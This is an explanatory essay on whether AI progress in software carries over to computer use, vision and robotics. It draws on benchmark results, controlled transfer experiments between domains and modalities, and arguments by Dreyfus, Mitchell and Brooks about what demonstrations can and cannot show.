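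It isn't clear why computer use was so far behind. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests a problem with vision or tools. But agents were also far behind on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot, so inaccurate clicks may not be the whole explanation.

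In a January 2026 post, METR repeated its conclusion that horizons differ between domains, this time "by orders of magnitude", and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on software is about 145 times longer, but the models differ and the software estimate has wide error bars. METR's measurement page also describes similar exponential trends at different levels. Apart from the coffee figure, both the post and the page refer back to the 2025 comparison, so they aren't new evidence that the growth rates still match.

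The gap has also become harder to measure for models with the longest software horizons. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point, nobody can say confidently how many times longer a model's software horizon is than its computer-use horizon.

### Computer use since 2025

When Epoch AI discussed OSWorld in 2025, the best system scored 42.5% and people scored about 73%. The best models had time horizons of about an hour on software tasks at the time, but the best system still failed more than half of OSWorld's tasks, which took people a median of about 112 seconds.

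By September 2026, developers were publishing results on a successor, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, with both times estimated by simulation. OSWorld 2.0 is a different test from the original, so Astra's near match with the human score on the original doesn't show that it has reached human level, and a line from 42.5% to 72.6% would not show a trend.

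The new scores also need careful interpretation because an agent can complete only part of a long task. An agent might fill in nine fields of a form correctly and get the tenth wrong. It would earn most of the marks under *partial credit* but none under *full completion*. If the 72.6% includes any partial credit, the share of tasks that Astra completed in full must be lower. That share is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole task without checking the result.

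METR's figures put the computer-use horizon at about two minutes in March 2025. At the 2025 rate of one doubling every four months, it would have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026. Astra's time of 40 minutes per task doesn't confirm this rough forecast, because a horizon measures how long tasks take people. Checking the forecast would require human times for the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and scores for tasks of different lengths.

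Computer use has improved, as earlier progress in software suggested it would. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 6.9 points higher than its predecessor in about 47% less time. But we can't use these scores to determine whether computer use is still about two years behind software, because they come from a different test and nobody can convert them into time horizons.

### Basic vision

Some models that answer university-level questions about pictures have trouble following a line through a tangle. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this weakness, with 388 questions that need very little language or general knowledge. They cover 22 kinds of task, including mazes, counting stacked blocks and finding the shape that differs from the rest.

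Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the vision test. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, although Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, the lowest of the six proprietary models, despite an estimated time horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks. Predicting the models' ranking on this test from their programming ability would have given a badly wrong order.

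*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark, based on tasks that children of six or seven can do. GPT-4o scored 40.05 and the later GPT-5 scored 67.33, against 95.32 for children, so the gap to the children fell by about half, from 55 points to 28. The human score is only a rough guide because just three children took part. The improvement between the two models is more informative, because they answered the same questions under the same conditions. GPT-5 was still weak at visual tracking, such as following entwined lines, where it scored 48.

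Better reasoning about text doesn't seem to be enough to close this gap. In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested models on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player must slide other vehicles out of the way to let a red car out. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when the text gave every car's position and size in numbers, but fell far behind when they had to work from a picture. The human group consisted of five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, but the models' own drop from text to picture doesn't depend on that group. Haznitrama and colleagues found similar trouble when they gave models psychological tests in picture form.

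Scores on BabyVision then rose steeply. In *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its 2026 model and includes results for models that could write and run Python code while they worked. The news site ProPakistani reprinted the comparison with the rival models' names.

| Who took the test | Conditions | BabyVision score |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | No AI | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Standard interface | 49.7% |
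| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard interface | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With Python | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 | With Python | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | With Python | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | With Python | 90.5% |

The gap between adults and the best system shrank from 44.4 points to 3.6. But the later systems could write programs to crop a picture, enlarge a detail or measure the position of a line, so the table combines the effect of newer models with the effect of a tool. The tool's effect varies greatly from test to test. In Moonshot AI's results, Python added about two points to Kimi K3's score on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and 18 points on ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual questions.

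A tool that enlarges pictures could help a vision-language model even if the model's own vision stays the same. Such a model divides a picture into patches and turns them into visual tokens, the numerical units that its language component reads. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) tested how well Qwen3.8-Flash-Next counted objects in a row. The model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens along the row. Its accuracy fell to 26.7% with one object per token and to zero with more. Yet a simple classifier that the team trained on the same visual tokens got the count right every time, so the information had reached the language component, which could not use it. Enlarging the picture spreads the objects over more tokens and makes the count easier to read.

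Cropping can also lower accuracy, because the model loses track of where the detail belongs. In another AllSpark test, on 50 BabyVision pictures, models located an enlarged detail in the full scene 72% of the time when they had the whole picture beside it, but only 40–58% of the time with the crop alone. Combining automatic resizing with an inspection tool that always returned the whole picture along with the crop raised average scores by 3.4 to 4.9 points across four models and 29 benchmarks, without retraining.

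On BabyVision, systems with tools almost closed the gap within months. The scores don't show that the models' unaided vision improved as much, and developers have also been able to prepare for the test since its questions became public in January. At the start of 2026, the models' lead in programming was a poor guide to how well they could see. By the summer, programming skill may have contributed to the gains, since a model that writes better code can write better programs for inspecting a picture. If so, programming skill is a component shared by coding and visual tasks. It would not help much on a task where the system has no time to write and run a program, such as reacting to a child who runs into the road.

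### Robots

Robot success rates vary widely between benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does short jobs such as opening a drawer. The 12% success rate for household tasks mentioned earlier (12.4% before rounding) comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which has longer activities, and counts only activities completed in full. BEHAVIOR-1K also runs in a simulator, so this figure measures performance on realistic virtual chores, not in people's homes.

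The two figures could describe robots with similar basic skills, because a long chore gives a robot many chances to fail. METR suggests that a system may have to get every step of a longer task right, so that its chances of success at each step multiply. If each step of a chore succeeded 89.4% of the time, independently of the others, a chore with 19 steps would succeed about 12% of the time (0.894¹⁹ ≈ 0.12). Someone who saw only the first figure might therefore think that robots had almost mastered manipulation, while someone who saw only the second might think that they could hardly do anything.

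This calculation is only an illustration, because the two benchmarks tested different systems, household activities require movement between rooms as well as manipulation, and a robot can sometimes recover from a mistake. But if the success rate for each step rose from 89.4% to 95%, the score on the short benchmark would rise by less than six percentage points, while success on the 19-step chore would triple to about 38%. At 99% per step, success on the chore would reach about 83%. A chart of the short benchmark would appear to level off while robots were becoming much more useful for long chores.

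Each of these two figures measures performance at a single point in time, so they can't show whether robots are catching up with software or falling further behind. Repeated scores on BEHAVIOR-1K under the same conditions would show how quickly performance on simulated chores is changing. For real chores, METR's two-minute figure for making coffee is a starting point, but calculating a doubling time would require later measurements of the same kind. Until then, anyone who applies the doubling time for software to household robots is assuming that progress will follow the pattern of computer use rather than driving. Driving is the closer match because it also involves acting in the physical world.

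## Training experiments on transfer between domains and modalities

A training experiment can test whether training a model in one field improves it in another. Researchers take identical copies of a model, train one copy on field A, keep everything else the same, and compare the copies on field B. If the trained copy does better by more than chance would explain, training on A caused the improvement. A trend line can't show whether progress in software will help household robots, because the systems on it differ in size, data, budget and release date.

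After training in one field, a model may score higher in another because it acquired a way of reasoning that works in both, or only because it learned to write its final answer where the marking program looks for it. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments is that the higher score doesn't show which of these happened.

### How the text experiments work

Most experiments on transfer between text domains use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each final answer, and training adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at a problem with one another:

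advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

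The method therefore depends on the model already succeeding some of the time. A model might have picked up a lot of mathematics during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but seldom use it well. Practice on almost any problem could then lead it to use what it already knows. Researchers call this elicitation, and they disagree about how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning it explains.

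### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six text domains, and tested each copy on all six. The domains were mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what a program does without running it).

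Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on problems from other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on problems from the same domain. The pattern was very similar for both model sizes.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, which included plenty of mathematics, code and science but little from the other domains. They found some support for this by giving models many attempts at each question. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, their final 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over the base model once each had 64 attempts, so training had mostly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. On logic-grid puzzles, training let the model solve problems that the base model missed even with many attempts. The contrast was weaker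 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which kept its advantage on AIME at every number of attempts tested.

Test difficulty could also explain part of this pattern. Within mathematics and code, training on data from other domains improved results on the easier tests much more than on the harder ones. Some of the logic and simulation tests were among the hardest, so tests in unfamiliar domains were often difficult too.

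Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Domains Interact*, using a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The logic problems are about islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles are of 36 other types. The table shows the change in each test score during training, in percentage points.

| Training data | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
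|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. But the model scored only 26% to 33% on the logic test after training on mathematics or anything else, compared with 97.7% after training on logic.

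The moderate gains in the science column probably overstate what the model learned about science. The test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests it often failed to give an answer the marking program could read. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both still below guessing. It could have made those gains just by learning to answer in the required format.

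A similar warning applies to the mathematics column, because Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores, much more in Qwen models than in other families. If a model improves at mathematics when its rewards are random, its improvement after logic training doesn't show that logic taught it mathematics. This is still transfer by the definition used here, since training in one domain caused improvement in another. But if the training only elicits abilities the model gained in pretraining, we shouldn't expect the gains to continue indefinitely.

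Some results are more favourable to broad transfer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced programs that generate endless problems of more than 100 kinds, so a model cannot succeed by memorising them. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic problems raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised the score on a set of pattern and cognition tasks by 13.3 points. But training on algebra or games lowered the score by about 2 points on ARC, a family of visual puzzles written out as text.

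Training on games also raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, even though the model learned little about the games. A skill the model barely acquired is unlikely to have transferred to algebra. The simpler explanation is that training elicited algebra ability the model already had. That would also fit the failure on ARC, where the model had little existing ability to elicit.

In these experiments, mathematics scores rise after training on almost anything, so a forecaster can infer little from a rise about which other skills the developer worked on. A large improvement on logic puzzles is more informative, because it usually means that someone trained the model on them.

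### Mathematics training that helped puzzles and hurt coding

Transfer can also be negative. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had also learned to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of writing short programs.

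| Model | Mathematics training | Puzzle average | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | 9.1% | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| Base | Yes | 24.1% | 82.0% | 39.2% |
| Instruct | No | 20.8% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| Instruct | Yes | 27.3% | 78.1% | 53.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles and impairs coding. But in the base model, the score on one coding test rose by 12 points while the score on the other fell by 26. Mathematics training can hardly have both improved and damaged the same programming ability, so something specific to the tests must have contributed.

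The prompt layout is a likely cause. In a separate check, Li and colleagues took a base model they had trained on puzzles and changed only the template, the standard text placed around each question. The model scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4% on MBPP, depending on the template, and between 0.6% and 30.7% on one of the two puzzle tests. The untrained base model had scored only 0.3% on that puzzle test, so much of its improvement there after mathematics training could also have come from answering in the right form.

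The instruct model gives better evidence, because it could follow instructions before the experiment. Its puzzle average rose by 6.5 points, while its scores on both coding tests fell, by 7 points on average. Training on a narrower kind of mathematics did more damage to the base model's coding. Its coding average fell from 67.5% to 29.6% after training on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

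By contrast, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found that training on mathematics improved coding. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. The disagreement could be due to their starting model, which had already learned from a stronger system to write out long chains of reasoning. A change in the form of its answers may therefore have harmed its performance less.

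In that experiment, training on mathematics or code lowered scores on medical, legal and financial questions. Hu and colleagues think this is because mathematics and code follow fixed logical steps, while a legal question requires judgement about loosely connected facts. Their results for the knowledge-heavy subjects only partly fit this explanation. Training on those subjects improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on the knowledge-heavy tests themselves, so it may be a mistake to treat them as one domain.

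Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the models they were built from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points inside the domains that the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points outside them. Changes outside the training domains ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 24. One size of a coding model fell by 23 points while another rose by 24, even though the developers had trained both by the same method. Results vary so much that a single model can't show how far reinforcement learning transfers.

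Training on mathematics can raise or lower a model's scores in other fields, depending on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its average score in other fields fell by 1.8 points. The same training raised a Llama model's average in those fields by 1.4 points. They stress that both models gained about 5 points more in mathematics than elsewhere, which is a consistent result about specialisation but doesn't settle whether mathematics training helps other fields.

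### Order, difficulty and mixture

The amount of transfer between two domains also depends on the order in which a model trains on them. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on the science test after training on science alone. Training on mathematics first and then science raised the score to 40.8%, but training on science first and then mathematics lowered it to 25.4%.

Training on harder problems can increase the damage to other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of all difficulties and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored higher on AIME, a mathematics test (21.7% versus 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval, which tests writing simple programs (73.1% versus 82.3%). Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would have thought the second copy was the better model.

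Training on several domains together avoids most of these losses. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six domains at once did about as well on each as a model trained on that domain alone. Li and colleagues found that the average coding score fell to 44.9% after training on mathematics and puzzles, but adding code to the training data prevented this drop. The finding that mathematics hurts coding therefore applies to training on mathematics without code. Companies that sell general assistants have good reason to train on both, so their customers may never see this effect.

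### Visual abilities from text

Transfer between modalities is harder to imagine than transfer between logic and mathematics, because a model trained only on text has never received an image. But it can still read that a cup usually sits on a saucer, and it can practise the kind of deduction that a question about a diagram requires.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They pretrained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone. Then they attached a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers a language model can use, and trained each model fairly briefly with pictures. Across more than 100 runs, they varied the text and kept the visual training the same.

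In one set of runs, every model trained on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the share of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) varied from none to all. Visual scores rose steadily until that share reached about 75%. A small amount of text describing how things look also helped, but adding more soon made little difference. Reasoning text apparently prepared the models for images better than visual descriptions did.

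These gains are real but too small to turn a weak vision model into a strong one. Across the 24 text mixtures that Han and colleagues compared, average visual scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

Text also helped some visual abilities much more than others. Training on more reasoning text raised scores on reasoning-heavy visual tests with all three vision encoders that Han and colleagues tried. Scores on perception tasks, such as reading small print in a picture, followed no consistent trend and depended more on the encoder and the visual training. Across 105 models of the same size, scores on perception-heavy tests were almost uncorrelated with scores on reasoning-heavy ones.

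This division helps explain results like BabyVision, where models with excellent reasoning failed at mazes and at following tangled lines. Training on more text can improve the conclusions a model draws from the details of a picture, but it can't supply details that the vision encoder or the visual training never made available.

### Adding text to a fixed amount of vision

Han and colleagues added vision to an already trained language model. Other researchers train a single network on text and images from the start, so they can vary the amount of text while keeping the amount of visual data fixed. The network learns to predict the next word in text and to remove added noise from images. Once it can remove noise well, it can generate a new image from pure noise.

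In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on different combinations of text and visual data, with up to 100 billion tokens of each. For any fixed amount of visual data, adding text data improved image generation: it reduced the error in removing noise and raised scores on GenEval, which tests how well images match written requests.

Tong and colleagues point out that the benefit probably arises because such requests are text. If that were the only reason, the result would only repeat what the experiments with text encoders and prompt-writing language models showed.

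In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford fixed the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. The network's error on images fell as text increased, even in tests with no written request, where better reading of requests can't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that language and images reflect a common structure in the world, so learning it from one makes it easier to learn from the other, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

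Image understanding also improved, with higher scores in all four groups of visual tests. The largest relative gains were in questions that need outside knowledge and in reading text and charts. The gains in reading text and charts seem to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that perception depends mostly on vision, but here the text and image training happened together, and a model that has learned more words can identify blurred words more accurately.

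Because the text was added on top of the visual data, the networks trained on more text also had more training overall. Tong and colleagues controlled for this in image understanding by holding the total at 100 billion tokens. A network trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion of ordinary text did better on such questions than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Unlabelled video and captioned images also worked well in place of the text.

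### What images do for language

The effects are much smaller in the reverse direction, from visual data to text. Tong and colleagues trained one network on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus an equal amount of video. The network trained with video predicted ordinary web text slightly better. Adding captioned images made text prediction slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the captions being worded differently from normal prose.

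Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, designed a cleaner test. They gave both networks in each pair the same amount of training on the same text in the same order, including the text that accompanies images on web pages. One network also received the images, and the other received meaningless padding of the same length in their place. Any difference between the two therefore came from the content of the images.

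They measured the difference with the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

gap = (loss with padding − loss with images) / loss with images

A positive gap means that images helped. Across model sizes from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those the network uses for each token), the gap for text with no pictures ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged almost exactly zero. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks also matched closely. For text that accompanied images, the gap was clearly positive and grew from about 3% at the smallest training budget to about 8% at the largest, so the networks learned from the images, but almost none of what they learned improved their reading of ordinary text.

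The one exception was that the largest model trained with images did better on some spatial problems posed entirely in words, such as keeping track of where objects are or planning a route. Its gains in geometry and everyday physics were less consistent. Images may help language models with text problems that describe a physical layout, a narrow but plausible benefit. Wu and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't establish whether repeating the training would give the same result.

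*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* separated learning to understand images from learning to generate them. The table combines its results.

| Training data added | Effect on language | Effect on image understanding | Effect on image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Not applicable | Improves | Improves |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | Not applicable | Improves |
| Image generation | Little or none | Little or none | Not applicable |

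Training on language helps with images far more than training on images helps with language, and learning to generate images helps least. The evidence that text helps vision comes mainly from three Meta studies that shared some researchers, data and tests, so they are not independent confirmations. The finding that training on images has little effect on language has better independent support, because Wu and colleagues worked at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

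### What the asymmetry means for someone watching pictures

In these experiments, training a network to generate images did not make it better with language. Better AI images are therefore evidence of better text models only to the extent that language training improved the images, and viewers usually can't tell how much it did.

Progress in text is stronger evidence of progress in images than the reverse. If a developer greatly improves the language training of a combined text-and-image system, there is a causal reason to expect better images from it.

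These results suggest that text models would hardly slow down if all work on image generation stopped, leaving aside the effect of any money and staff this freed. Image generators, however, would lose one source of improvement if work on language stopped. Because image generation depends partly on language work, progress in image generators is a delayed and unreliable indicator of progress in language models.

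### From small models to frontier systems

All these experiments used models far smaller than the products people usually have in mind. The text experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and between 3,000 and 40,000 training problems per domain. Most of them used Qwen models, whose mathematics scores seem unusually easy to raise. Their tests were short questions with checkable answers, so they don't show whether training on mathematics would help a system manage a week-long project.

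Model size could change the results in either direction. Hu and colleagues found that gains grew faster with size inside the training domain than outside it, which would make larger models more specialised. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the value of images for captioned text grew with computing power, while their value for plain text stayed near zero. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that its main findings held in networks with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. This suggests the findings survive modest increases in scale, but the largest systems remain untested.

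The asymmetry seems more likely than any particular number to hold in larger systems, because it appeared at several model sizes and in experiments with different designs. The size of a gain from logic to mathematics is much less likely to carry over, because even among small models it depended on the starting model, the prompt and the order of training.

### General-purpose models controlling robots

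Robot movement would be a harder test of transfer than pictures, because text and images contain so little of the information a robot arm needs. Results from navigation are somewhat encouraging. Tong and colleagues trained networks to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next, which is much easier than picking up a cup, and used the predictions to plan routes. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to the robot recordings worked better than adding 50 billion more tokens of robot recordings. With the total amount of data fixed, robot recordings needed to make up only about 1% of it for competitive results.

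Outsiders can't run controlled training experiments on frontier models, but they can compare one generation with the next. In Anthropic's July 2026 robot tests of general-purpose models, the composite score more than tripled, from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. But when the models had to control a robot arm directly, the rate of full success stayed between 0 and 5.5%.

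Both results can be true because a model can control a robot in very different ways. Under direct control, the model has to specify the arm's movements itself, and a small error in position can make the gripper miss. Through a higher-level interface, a model might only have to choose an action such as "pick up the block" or write a short program, while other software works out the movements. This is much closer to what language models already do well. Completed tasks under direct control were too rare to explain much of the rise in the composite, so most of the rise must have come from other ways of controlling robots or from partial progress.

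Robot control is not the main purpose of these models, so the tests come close to separating the deep and contingent explanations. The rise in the composite is some evidence that general progress carries over to robot control, but the low rate of full success under direct control suggests that it has not yet extended to precise movement.

But comparing generations doesn't isolate the cause, because Mythos Preview and Opus 4 differ in more than their training on A. The newer model may have had better vision, more practice at programming, more computing power or more data about robots, and any of these could have raised the composite. Better programming alone might account for much of the increase if the models controlled the robots by writing code. Anthropic could test this by training two copies of the same model, one with the extra programming practice and one without, and giving both the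 same robot to control.

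## What a demonstration can and cannot show

People outside the laboratories seldom see controlled experiments. They usually see demonstrations, which are pictures, transcripts or videos of a system succeeding at something. A genuine demonstration proves that the task is possible under the conditions shown, and sometimes that is what people were arguing about.

A single success does not establish a system's *reliability*, which is how often it would succeed if it tried again, or its *range*, which is how far the objects, surroundings or wording can change before it starts to fail. It also leaves open how much money, time and human help the success required. A demonstration reveals least about transfer to other tasks. A video of a robot folding a shirt, for example, does not show whether the same training improved the robot's performance on anything else.

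Reliability is the easiest of these to put numbers on. If a system succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, it will succeed n times in a row with probability pⁿ. A single success is unsurprising even from a system that usually fails. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts, we would need to see about 300 successes in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Even then, if every attempt used the same shirt, we would know little about how the robot handles other shirts.

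### Warnings from Dreyfus, Mitchell and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, attacked the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that researchers "have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that every improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a moon landing. A graph of the monkey's height would look encouraging, but climbing taller trees will never get it to the moon. Calling a success a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal.

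In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) quotes both brothers and shows that the habit has lasted. People described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps of this kind. She argues that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people assume the whole field is much closer to general AI. In her view, they overlook common sense, the obstacle that has repeatedly stopped narrow successes from leading further.

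Mitchell also blames the names researchers give their tests. Models beat people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar benchmarks, which led to headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading. These benchmarks covered only a limited version of reading, and in many such tests a model can pick the right answer from statistical patterns without having the skill the test is named after.

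The roboticist Brooks (2017) describes the habit behind these mistakes, which is that we see a *performance* and infer a wider *competence*. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us confident directions, we expect that person to know how to pay for the bus as well. Such inferences usually work because people who have one skill tend to have related ones. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell us what shape a Frisbee is and whether a baby could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question.

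Another of his examples shows that we generalise from failures too. If a shop assistant sends us to the garden tools when we ask for electrical fittings, we won't ask the same person where to find a bathroom tap. He doesn't use the example to discuss sceptics, but it applies to them too. Someone who decides that AI can't reason because an image generator drew a bear with two heads instead of three is also treating a machine like a person.

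Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of something similar in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He mocked Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, and argued that Dreyfus treated an inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to think that none would.

### Why language models generalised when chess programs did not

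Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the better chess programs that followed have still only played chess. GPT-3 led to models that write software, solve olympiad problems and answer questions about photographs, including questions like those Brooks asked about the Frisbee. Mitchell listed both systems together, but her warning has held up much better for Deep Blue than for GPT-3.

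Brooks (2015) explains in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that chess programs search through possible moves and use rules of thumb to score the resulting positions. Faster search makes them better at chess, but it doesn't help them explain a move or teach a beginner. Brooks adds in a later essay that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, but Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo could not.

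A language model learns to predict text on every subject people write about, using the same parameters for all of them. Its input and output are also general, unlike those of the chess computer Deep Blue, so anyone can test the unchanged model on a legal question after a mathematical one.

The best evidence that this breadth mattered is that it helped with individual tasks. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) recall that during the last decade, adapting a broadly pretrained language model to a task began to work better than training a specialist from scratch. Chess programs such as Deep Blue never became a better starting point for building other systems, such as translators.

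Dreyfus's argument counts against anyone who relies on an early success alone, but it doesn't show that early successes never lead to further progress. A win at chess and a fluent paragraph were both impressive, but the systems behind them differed in how they worked and what else they could do.

A language model can do many things, but its performance on one task may not be representative of its other abilities. A developer can train a general model heavily on one kind of problem, and the small language model that mastered puzzles about liars did so only after practising them. Games also still expose a weakness in current systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience, and reported that current systems struggle to do so.

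### The image bet, request by request

Most demonstrations have no agreed standard of success. The bet between Alexander and Vitor is valuable because they fixed the five requests and the pass mark three years in advance. To pass, a generator had to produce at least one fully correct picture in ten for three of the five requests. Alexander could choose the generator, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Robots could stand in for people because some generators refused to draw humans.

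In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory after giving Google's Imagen three out of five. He was generous in accepting a robot in a small hat as the farmer. He also took the result as further evidence that larger models and ordinary progress can sometimes solve very difficult problems.

Alexander's readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his staff to judge the pictures. They passed only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander accepted the score of one out of five and agreed to wait. But he had already used the two other pictures he had counted as passes to support a broader belief about AI.

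In January 2024, five of Chen's raters judged ten pictures per request from each of two newer generators. Midjourney got all 50 wrong. DALL·E 3 got 11 right, but they covered only two of the requests, one fewer than it needed. The table gives the judgements for the leading generator in each round.

| Request | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL·E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
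|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 correct | Fail | Pass |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass | 9 of 10 correct | Pass | Pass |
| Digital art: child riding a llama through a desert, bell on its tail | Pass | Fail | 0 of 10 correct | Pass | Pass |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 correct | Fail | Pass |
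| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 correct | Pass | Pass |

Surge AI also checked borderline cases by showing two of the astronaut pictures to people who had not seen the request and asking them to describe the scene. This is a good check because people who know what a picture should contain are more likely to find it there. For one picture, the viewers described a fox floating beside or in front of the astronaut, not in the astronaut's arms. For the other, someone saw a cherry in the fox's mouth and nobody mentioned lipstick.

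The terms of the bet rewarded a generator more for being able to produce a correct picture than for doing so reliably. If each picture is correct with probability p, the probability of at least one correct picture in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 89% when p is 20% and 52% when p is 7%. DALL·E 3 therefore got the same credit for the farmer, which it usually drew wrongly, as for the cat, which it nearly always drew correctly.

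ChatGPT 4o did much better than the terms required, drawing all five scenes correctly at the first attempt, although Gwern had to allow for a yellow tint to call the basketball red. If the five requests were a fair sample of similar ones, a generator that succeeded less than 55% of the time would have had at most a 5% chance of getting all five right. Alexander himself concluded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some details right by coincidence.

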